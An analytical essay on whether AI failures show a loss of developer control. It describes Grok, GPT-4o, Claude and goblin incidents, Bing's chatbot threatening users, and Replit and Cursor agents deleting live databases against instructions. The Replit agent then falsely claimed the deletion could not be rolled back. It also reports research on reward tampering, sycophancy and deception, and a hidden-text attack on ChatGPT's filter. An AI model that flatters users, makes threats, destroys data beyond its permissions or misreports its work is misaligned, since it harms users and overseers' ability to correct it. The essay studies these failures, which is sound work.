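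xAI promised in May to publish all of Grok's instructions, but the programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness never appeared in the history of the published prompts. Outsiders might have spotted the offending lines if xAI had published them. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended automating the updates.

Neither incident shows a model ignoring its instructions. In May, a single employee could steer Grok's replies on a worldwide platform, so xAI lacked control over its own staff's access to the prompt. In July, Grok followed instructions that xAI had meant to discard, and the company was still able to stop the bot.

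### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

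Some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before release measured it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers' impressions on the basis of the automated evaluations and the A/B test.

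A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the test measured whether users liked the answers. Users like flattery, so the model's flattery may have raised its score. In the terms Hägele and colleagues apply to models' errors, the measurement suffered from bias rather than variance, and adding more users would have reduced only the variance.

OpenAI watched the early reactions to the release over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The full repair came about five days after the first release. That is quick for software on this scale, but by OpenAI's count, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and some of them were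 asking it for deeply personal advice.

The company then decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems, including hallucination, block a launch even if the statistics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

### Anthropic's server faults

The faults at Anthropic were harder to find because most answers were still normal and the model had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the machines and software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

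On 5 August Anthropic's systems began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers sharply increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

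On 25 August a faulty configuration reached some servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer, and programmers sometimes got code with obvious syntax errors.

Around the same time, Anthropic changed the software that chooses each token. Claude's software normally discards the least likely tokens and draws from the rest. To save time, it used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which sometimes missed the top one. In the earlier invented example, a bot continued "Your subscription works on" with "any" 67% of the time, "several" 24% and "one" 9%. If the software dropped "any", the other two would share the whole probability, and the chance of "one" would rise to about 27%. A false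 one-device rule would then be three times as likely, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

Anthropic had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. That fault was hard to investigate because it could come and go depending on which calculations ran before it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

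Anthropic normally tests such changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases them to a small group first. Those tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong token in the middle of an answer. The company also admits its evaluations were too noisy. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random variation.

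The control chart for a chatbot with a usual error rate of 4% shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that misrouting doubles the error rate of the affected answers to 8%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate is

0.992 × 4% + 0.008 × 8% ≈ 4.03%.

If 4% of correctly routed answers are bad, and 8% of those from the wrong servers are, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate of bad answers only to 4.03%. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, the rate is only 4.64%. Both rates are below 5.9%, the upper limit of normal variation for a sample of 1,000 answers. To lower that limit to 4.03%, staff would have to check about 3.4 million answers a day. If they checked 1,000 misrouted answers separately, however, the 8% rate would stand out on the first day. It is therefore more practical to test each group of servers by itself. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations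 continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Its privacy rules then slowed the search by limiting when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. The engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to reproduce the fault. A company could find faults faster by letting its engineers read everything, but many users would not accept that loss of privacy in exchange for fewer errors. Anthropic chose instead to build better tools for investigating the cases that users report.

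The repairs also took some time. Anthropic undid the faulty configuration on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. It fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix reached its own services and Google's cloud only by 16 September, and Amazon's cloud later still. It rolled back the token software for one model on 4 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved. On 12 September Anthropic announced that one of them had also affected an older model, Opus 3. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4, although its engineers had never reproduced the fault there.

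New faults followed in March and April 2026, this time in Claude Code and related products. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed the change on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March it introduced a bug, fixed on 10 April, that kept deleting Claude's record of its earlier reasoning in some long sessions, so that Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The third change was the word limits of 16 April. As before, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to separate from normal variation, and its internal tests failed to reproduce the problems. When it later used its models to review the code behind the forgetfulness, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not, so some faults of this kind may become easier to catch.

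### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI took months to deal with its models' habit of mentioning goblins, partly because the habit was so harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company reviewed its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the review. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% and use of "gremlin" 52%, but OpenAI did not find either rise especially alarming.

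With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and this time OpenAI compared different groups of users, which led it to the Nerdy personality. With 2.5% of the responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare answers that contained the words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't, and this exposed the reward for playful language. The company also tracked how often the words appeared during training. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggested that their use had spread from the Nerdy training.

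OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. It also removed the reward and filtered examples mentioning such creatures out of its training data, although most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The ban in Codex's instructions suppressed the words but didn't remove the model's tendency to use them.

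A rollback, which had worked within a day for GPT-4o, was hardly an option. References to mythical creatures had become more common since GPT-5.1 or earlier, and going back to a model without the habit would have meant giving up months of progress to fix a minor fault.

### The failures compared

| Failure | Cause | Share affected | Time to detect | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
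| Grok, May 2025 | An employee changed the prompt without permission. | xAI gave no figure. | Hours. Users noticed first. | Stricter review of changes and publication of prompts | Yes. A similar change had caused trouble in February, and other bad instructions did in July. |
| Grok, July 2025 | An update restored old instructions. | xAI gave no figure. | Less than a day | A pause after 16 hours, then removal of the old code | The incident itself followed those of February and May. |
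| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New rewards and other changes favoured flattery. | Potentially everyone who used the updated model | About three days from the start of the release | A new system prompt, then a rollback | Users called GPT-5.1 overfamiliar in November, which is a related complaint. |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Misrouted requests, a faulty configuration and a fault in choosing tokens | Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and 16% in the worst hour. | More than three weeks for the misrouting, and about a week for the stray characters | Corrected routing and rollbacks | Different faults in March and April 2026 |
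| Goblins, 2025–2026 | A reward for playful language | Nerdy gave 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. | OpenAI saw the habit in November and found the cause several months later. | Retirement of the personality, changed training and a ban in Codex | Yes, in GPT-5.5 |

In every case, people using or trying out the chatbot noticed something wrong before automated tests detected it. Such tests usually check for faults that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had no reason to count mentions of goblins, and Anthropic added a test for stray Thai characters only after they had appeared. Users aren't limited to faults that somebody has anticipated, but they also complain about many things that aren't faults, and developers have to tell the two apart.

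Almost all of the figures in this comparison come from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI described their mistakes in unusual detail, but outsiders can't check, for example, whether misrouting peaked at 16%. Companies are also more likely to publish such accounts when they have found and fixed the fault.

### The names ChatGPT would not print

None of these companies solved its problem with a filter alone, and a case from late 2024 suggests why. Users found that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever it was about to print the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

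Brian Hood's name was probably the first on the list. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed corporate misconduct, but ChatGPT claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, an American law professor, and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article as evidence. In 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, Turley said that OpenAI had never contacted him.

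The filter checked ChatGPT's text for the names, and tricks with the prompt didn't get around it. When a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, the conversation still ended. A filter can block every exact occurrence of a name, whereas retraining only makes the name less likely to appear.

But the filter worked only in ChatGPT. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. The filter had not taught the underlying model what Hood really did, and it would not have stopped the model from repeating the bribery story to those companies' customers. Even within ChatGPT, a name filter doesn't block a false story that identifies someone only as, say, the mayor of a particular town.

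The filter also blocked a lot of harmless text. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed that an attacker could cut off someone else's conversation by hiding the name in faint letters in an image. A website could have kept ChatGPT from reading its pages by adding one of the names. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" and said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

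Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, asked OpenAI about his own name and described the answer in an article reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI told him that it had blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about those people. The company had apparently checked a few professors' names in 2023 and disliked what the model wrote about Zittrain, who had never complained. It added the filter as a patch early that year, and nearly two years later it was still planning something more refined.

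More sophisticated filters can assess the meaning of a text instead of looking for fixed words, but when errors are rare, they can block far more good answers than bad ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous falsehood, and a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of good answers. Out of a million answers, it would stop 90 dangerous ones and let 10 through, but it would also block almost 10,000 good ones. A company might accept that for advice on doses of medicine, but it would make little sense for preventing a help desk chatbot from inventing rules about logins.

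### Copies that the developer cannot recall

These corrections affect only the copies of the model that the developer runs. If the developer has published the weights, other people can run copies on their own machines, and the developer's filters, prompts and rollbacks don't affect those copies.

Google faced this problem with Gemma, a family of models with public weights. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had fabricated news stories about her. On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, "to prevent confusion". VentureBeat reported that the model remained available through Google's API, so Google had only partly withdrawn even the copies it ran itself.

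In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a press release from her office, Senator Marsha Blackburn replies to Google that the removal "does nothing" to prevent defamation, since developers had already installed the same weights in hundreds of applications. She also writes that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. That is probably the number of downloads rather than people, as one company can download a model many times. But even a thousand independent copies would be too many for Google to track down and correct.

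According to Blackburn, Google described the false stories as hallucinations of the kind that all large language models produce. If so, they were an ordinary reliability problem, except that Google couldn't fix it everywhere. The company could train and release a better Gemma, but it couldn't make anyone install it. A carmaker can't force owners to bring in a defective car either, but it can usually write to them, whereas a developer may not know who is using its model.

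Google had given up this control deliberately, but whoever runs a copy still controls that copy and can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off. Zittrain sees a possible advantage in having many different models, including open ones, because people might treat any single answer as less authoritative, though bad answers would be harder to correct in one place.

### Whether slow control is still control

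Shutting down a system, one of the three abilities that make up control, never failed at xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic, though only xAI chose to stop its whole bot. Google lacks this ability for other people's copies of Gemma, which it can no longer stop.

In most cases the developers failed to direct their chatbots' behaviour, for different reasons. OpenAI's rewards taught GPT-4o to flatter users and its successors to talk about goblins, neither of which the company wanted. At Anthropic, the software between the model and the user distorted the answers, though the model's weights were sound. Grok is the exception, because it followed its instructions too closely. The failure was in xAI's organisation, which let the wrong instructions through.

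Modifying a system worked whenever the company knew what to change. It worked least well with the goblins, since OpenAI could change the training of later models but had to mask the habit in GPT-5.5. On 10 August, Anthropic was technically able to correct the routing within days, but it did not yet know that the routing was wrong. Nyholm counts monitoring and understanding as parts of control, and on that view Anthropic's control was impaired from the day the fault began. A definition of control limited to directing, modifying and shutting down would not count this as an impairment.

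Control that takes weeks to exercise still counts as control under Kalman's definition, which requires only that the controller can reach the chosen state in a finite time. In practice, how quickly the controller must act depends on what can happen in the meantime. An oil tanker may need several kilometres to stop. That is good enough on the open sea, but if a fishing boat appears 500 metres ahead, the captain can't avoid a collision by stopping.

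The harm from a chatbot fault is roughly the share of answers affected, multiplied by how long the fault lasts and by the damage each bad answer does. From 5 to 29 August, Anthropic misrouted about 0.8% of requests. If traffic was steady, that is as many requests as a total failure would affect in less than five hours. Most of those requests probably produced a slightly worse answer, and the user could try again. Grok's fault in July lasted only 16 hours but put praise for Hitler on a public network, where a later correction could not reach everyone who had read it. A slow response was therefore adequate for Anthropic's fault in early August, and almost certainly for the goblins, but xAI's much faster response came too late to prevent serious offence.

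A developer that needs weeks to correct a fault still controls how its chatbot will behave after the fix, but not the answers it gives before then. That is tolerable when the answers are text that people can check or ignore, but much less so when an agent acts on its own. If an OpenAI agent began deleting users' files, rolling it back to an earlier version five days later might not recover them.

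## Whether unwanted outputs are evidence of lost control

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, and within days the chatbot was threatening people. It told Seth Lazar, a philosopher in Australia, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Bengio and colleagues call this chatbot misaligned, without naming it. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalls a two-hour conversation on Valentine's Day in which the chatbot, under the name Sydney, tried to break up his marriage.

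People who see such outputs as proof of lost control rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with three premises:

1. The developer did not want the output.
2. The developer could not predict or prevent it.
3. Controlling a system means being able to prevent it from doing what one does not want.

If all three are true, the developer does not control the system. OpenAI trained the model underlying Bing's chatbot and Microsoft deployed it, but the argument applies to either company in the same way.

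### Wanting, predicting and preventing

Microsoft clearly did not want the threats. Fortune (2023) quotes Jordi Ribas, the company's vice president for search and AI, who wrote of answers "in a tone that we did not intend". But a company can accept the risk of an output it doesn't want. A comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the release that the chatbot needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". If that is right, Microsoft accepted a risk that it could have reduced by training the chatbot further.

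For almost every error, the developer could not have predicted the exact words. According to Bengio and colleagues, even a model's developers often can't explain its behaviour, predict the specific ways it will fail, or show that it won't. But a developer can foresee that errors will occur without foreseeing which ones. A life insurer with 100,000 customers knows roughly how many of them will die next year, but not who. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 turns hostile and that a chatbot has a million conversations a day. Its developer can expect about ten hostile conversations a day, and almost always between one and nineteen, without knowing which users will have them.

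A developer may also foresee the kind of error its chatbot will make. Fortune quotes an observer who found a complaint on Microsoft's website, apparently from November 2022, that seemed to describe the same behaviour. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. Semafor's reporter could forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but thought they should have known that chatbots tend to behave erratically when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when Twitter users got its chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day.

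Preventing an error takes even less foresight. A fence around a swimming pool prevents drownings although nobody knows which child would have fallen in. About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. Ribas had blamed very long conversations, which could confuse the model. Mikhail Parakhin, who was in charge of Bing, explained that the model lost track of who had said what, so in the middle of a quarrel it continued the quarrel. If they were right, Microsoft could have set the limit before the launch and prevented many of the threats without predicting any of them.

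OpenAI's goblins support the argument better, because the company hadn't foreseen even that kind of error and so couldn't have designed a safeguard specifically for it. Reading every answer before it went out would still have caught the goblins, but no company can do that for hundreds of millions of users.

### Airlines, hospitals and employers

The most doubtful premise is that control requires being able to prevent every unwanted result. An airline can't rule out late flights, lost suitcases or crashes, a hospital can't prevent every infection, and an employer can't prevent every rude email from an employee. By that standard, none of them would control their own operations.

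It is more sensible to require that developers keep unwanted outputs rare enough for what is at stake, and respond when one occurs. An airline that loses one suitcase in a thousand has its baggage handling under control, but if it lost one aircraft in a thousand flights, its safety would not be under control. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. That rate of bad suggestions would be tolerable in a chatbot that names pets, but a hospital that relied on such answers would not have its treatments under control.

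Defenders of the argument can reply that the comparison is too favorable to developers, because investigators can usually trace a plane crash to a part or a decision, whereas nobody can trace a chatbot's sentence through the weights in the same way. But people can control things they don't fully understand, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out about jet engines.

Employers do have an advantage over developers because their employees differ, so one clerk's errors don't spread to the whole office. All copies of a model share the same weights, however, so a fault in one is normally a fault in all. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents running on the same model may fail in the same way, although they found little evidence of this in real use.

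AI errors can also be stranger than human ones. An essay in Prospect is sympathetic to treating AI as an ordinary technology but objects to the word "normal" because it implies that AI fails in ways people already understand. Its example is Grok's fixation on South Africa, which an employee's change to the prompt explains quite well. Invented court cases and stray Thai greetings would be better examples.

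These differences are good reasons to demand more testing of a chatbot than of a new clerk. But the argument still fails, because under the more sensible requirement a single threat or invented rule isn't enough to show whether the company has lost control. That also depends on how often such outputs occur, how much harm they do, and whether the company can make them rarer.

### Errors as a warning about more capable systems

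A weaker argument is that today's errors are a sign that developers' methods will fail once AI is powerful enough for failure to be disastrous, even if the errors aren't themselves a loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die*, is that an artificial superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth.

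Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted", a bit like an organism, and that they already "do things nobody asked for and nobody wanted". Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs score well. Many different inner tendencies could produce the same good scores, and the developer doesn't choose among them. Differences between these tendencies appear only later, in conditions unlike those of training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food. Humans then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide no energy.

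Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place, so going to that place earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still play the game well, but it had learned a different goal from the one they intended.

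So far this is a reason to expect only more surprises like the goblins. The argument for catastrophe also depends on the claim that a superintelligent system could prevent people from correcting it, so they would have to get it right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares think a space probe is a better comparison than an airliner, because an airline can learn from a crash and change its other aircraft, but engineers can't retrieve a probe for repairs after launch.

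Yampolskiy has a similar worry, based on unpredictability. As Uuk and colleagues summarise his argument, people can't reliably control actions they can't predict. He has also argued that nobody could predict every decision of an intelligence greater than their own, because a person who did so would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent.

A chess player who faces a much stronger program can't predict its moves but can confidently predict that it will win. A hallucinating chatbot's unpredictability is almost the opposite, because people can predict that it will fail on some questions but not what it will write. Sam invented a rule about logins because it lacked an ability or a piece of information, so the email is poor evidence about systems that would be unpredictable because they were too clever.

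How much an error counts as a warning depends on what each side would have expected. In the language of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(error, if the methods will fail) / P(error, if they won't).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's methods will fail on far more capable systems. They might expect to see hallucinations with a probability of 99% if the methods will fail and 95% if they won't. Seeing a hallucination then multiplies the odds of failure by 99/95, which raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. Unwanted behavior that persists after the developer tries to remove it might have a probability of 60% if the methods will fail and 20% if they won't. Seeing that would triple the odds and raise the probability from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why one failed repair can be stronger evidence than a thousand reports of made-up facts.

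Uuk and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to a failed repair. Researchers trained models on tasks that the models could cheat at, starting with easy ones. In fewer than one in a hundred runs, a model then rewrote the program that calculated its reward, which nobody had trained it to do. Further training made this rarer at best and didn't eliminate it. The set-up was artificial, so it isn't clear how often this would happen in ordinary training.

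Unwanted outputs that surprise researchers are also evidence of lost control. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis. They wrote that a mature science of alignment "would be able to predict such phenomena in advance".

The trend also depends on the type of error. Bengio and colleagues write that hallucinations and many other failures have generally become less likely since January 2025. They also report early evidence that more capable systems are better at finding unwanted behaviour that their training happens to reward. If both trends continue, chatbots will make fewer mistakes while the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares gets worse. The error rate would then be a poor measure of that problem.

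### The case for gradual correction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from errors. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with control "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and people spending a growing share of their work controlling AI. They argue that a company will normally let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI that takes orders too literally would therefore fail long before anyone let it run a power station.

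On this view, Bing's chatbot failed an early test in public when it made threats, and Microsoft then corrected it. A year later, Roose wrote that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that limiting the length of conversations changed what users saw but not the model, and that developers may understand a boring chatbot no better than a rude one. Parakhin's explanation makes the threats look more like the chatbot continuing a pattern than following a plan, but it came from Microsoft, which had the most to gain if the cause was harmless.

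Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for systems that fail visibly at small tasks. It is weaker for systems like the agent in the coin experiment, which would have passed every test in which the coin stayed where it was. The argument also assumes that companies increase an AI's powers slowly, but competition may discourage them from doing so.

Narayanan and Kapoor are partly discussing different systems from Yudkowsky and Soares. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that they don't apply their division of labour between humans and AI to superintelligence, a notion they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is only about superintelligence. Someone could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about every chatbot on the market and still fear what Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Whether that fear is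 justified depends on whether such a system is possible and whether weaker systems would fail in similar ways first, while people can still correct them, and Bing's threats don't settle either question.

### When an error becomes an action

Bing's chatbot could search the web and write text, but it could not hack Lazar. The same words would be much more alarming from an agent with access to his email. Bengio and colleagues note that people have fewer chances to intervene with agents, because an agent's errors take effect without a human reading them first.

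In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent made by Replit. He described what he wanted and left the programming to the agent, a practice called vibe coding. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says that he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

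According to Fortune (2025), the agent wrote afterwards that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since language models can write plausible confessions that are inaccurate. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so a hallucination would explain the statement just as well.

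Either way, the false statement could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, a temporary loss would have become permanent. People trying to regain control of a system often depend on its output, and a hallucination at that moment can make them miss the chance. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between affordances, the things a system has the technical means to reach, and permissions, the actions it is authorised to take with them. Lemkin withdrew the agent's permission to change the database by telling it not to, but the agent still had the technical access. SaaStr says that nobody could truly enforce a freeze on Replit's platform.

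Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Within 72 hours he announced that the company would keep live databases separate from those used for development, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Replit had failed to direct its agent but could quickly modify the system around it. Separating the databases limits the damage when the agent doesn't follow instructions, though it doesn't make the agent more likely to follow them.

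A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. It was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, the product whose support bot, Sam, had invented the one-device rule a year earlier. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted them. The agent then listed the safety rules it had broken.

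TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. The agent also had an access token, a kind of digital key, that worked far beyond the test environment it was supposed to operate in. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data was back after 30 hours of chaos.

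Nobody can read an alert, understand it and stop an agent within nine seconds, so people have to exercise control in advance by deciding what the agent can access. The usual rule in security engineering, called least privilege, is to give a program only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues recommend this rule for AI, but they also expect companies to relax it as agents become more useful. Judging by the PocketOS incident, some already seem to have done so. The incident is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that systems earn access gradually, though the remedies in both cases were ordinary precautions of the kind they favour.

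Some losses are harder to reverse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season in autumn 2026, so the show couldn't air. If the report is accurate, people could still switch off the agent at any time and regained control of it almost at once, but they couldn't control the consequences of the deletion.

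### Malfunctions without a wrong aim

None of these deletions requires an agent with a hidden plan, and Stix and colleagues argue that a serious loss of control may not require one either. They divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunctions", in which a system stops working as intended although its aims are fine. In their harmless example of a pure malfunction, early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain username. The username had its own token in the models' vocabulary but was so rare that the models had never learned to use it.

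A more recent deletion may be of the same type. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer alleged that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction looks like a folder but leads to another place on the disk, so a program that deletes the contents of what seems to be a spare copy may delete the originals. An agent could make this mistake while trying to do what its user wanted.

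Stix and colleagues fear that such a fault could trigger a loss of control once AI systems are in a "state of vulnerability", in which the systems have enough ability, access and authority to cause one. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, pure malfunctions would still be possible, and nobody could prove beforehand that none would ever occur. Stix and colleagues conclude that every deployment therefore carries some risk.

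The arithmetic of dice supports them if the odds stay the same. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

But industries often learn from their faults. If the yearly chance began at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total chance would never reach 10%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than companies hand over access. Stix and colleagues give reasons to think they won't, such as competition between companies and between states.

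A malfunction also need not do enormous harm. Chatbots malfunction constantly, and even an AI that ran a power grid could put a Thai greeting into a report without any danger. To show that disaster is likely, Stix and colleagues would need to estimate how often a fault hits something critical and spreads before anyone can isolate it, and they don't. Their argument makes it reasonable to plan for pure malfunctions in power grids or armies, but it provides little basis for judging how likely a catastrophe is.

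### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A pure malfunction doesn't seem to meet the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for a loss of control, because it involves no tendency to undermine control. They disagree with Stix and colleagues mostly about what people lose. A faulty system that doesn't resist can do irreversible damage, and Stix and colleagues would count that as a loss of control even though its operators can still switch it off.

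The tendency could come from people who deliberately direct an AI to undermine control, or from training. Training can cause it when the goal only approximates what the developer wants. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made models better at convincing human judges that they were right, without making them right more often. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct goal, as in the coin experiment. Neither cause requires the model to make more factual errors.

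Three features of the environment matter: how critical the systems the AI works with are, what it can reach, and what it is authorised to do. Bing's chatbot produced text that seemed to show a harmful tendency, but it had almost no ability or opportunity to act on it. The agents at Replit and PocketOS had the opportunity to destroy data, but the reports do not show that they tried to escape correction. Errors like these are mainly evidence about the environment, because they show that the agents had access nobody should have granted.

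### How strong the research evidence is

Uuk and colleagues based their rating of "weakly plausible" on their grading of 19 studies of such abilities and tendencies. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of that property, and would apply outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. They classed a study as "speculative" if its score on any of these points was insufficient, as weak evidence for or against the property if its scores were mostly cautionary, and as strong evidence if they were mostly reasonable.

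Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 judgements in all. None of them was "highly plausible". Six of the eight properties were weakly plausible. Of these, strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven judgements. Two studies gave opposite results on the ability to replicate, so the result was "speculative". Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, was "weakly implausible".

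The grades depend on how strict the judges are. Six properties would be speculative under stricter standards, while strategic deception and agency, the ability to act independently towards goals, would be highly plausible under more generous ones. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found only weak evidence. They cite other researchers' warning that the field could repeat the mistake of the 1970s ape language studies by reading human-like strategy into simpler behaviour.

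However, no study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape would risk letting it escape. The danger could therefore be serious even though this kind of evidence for it is weak.

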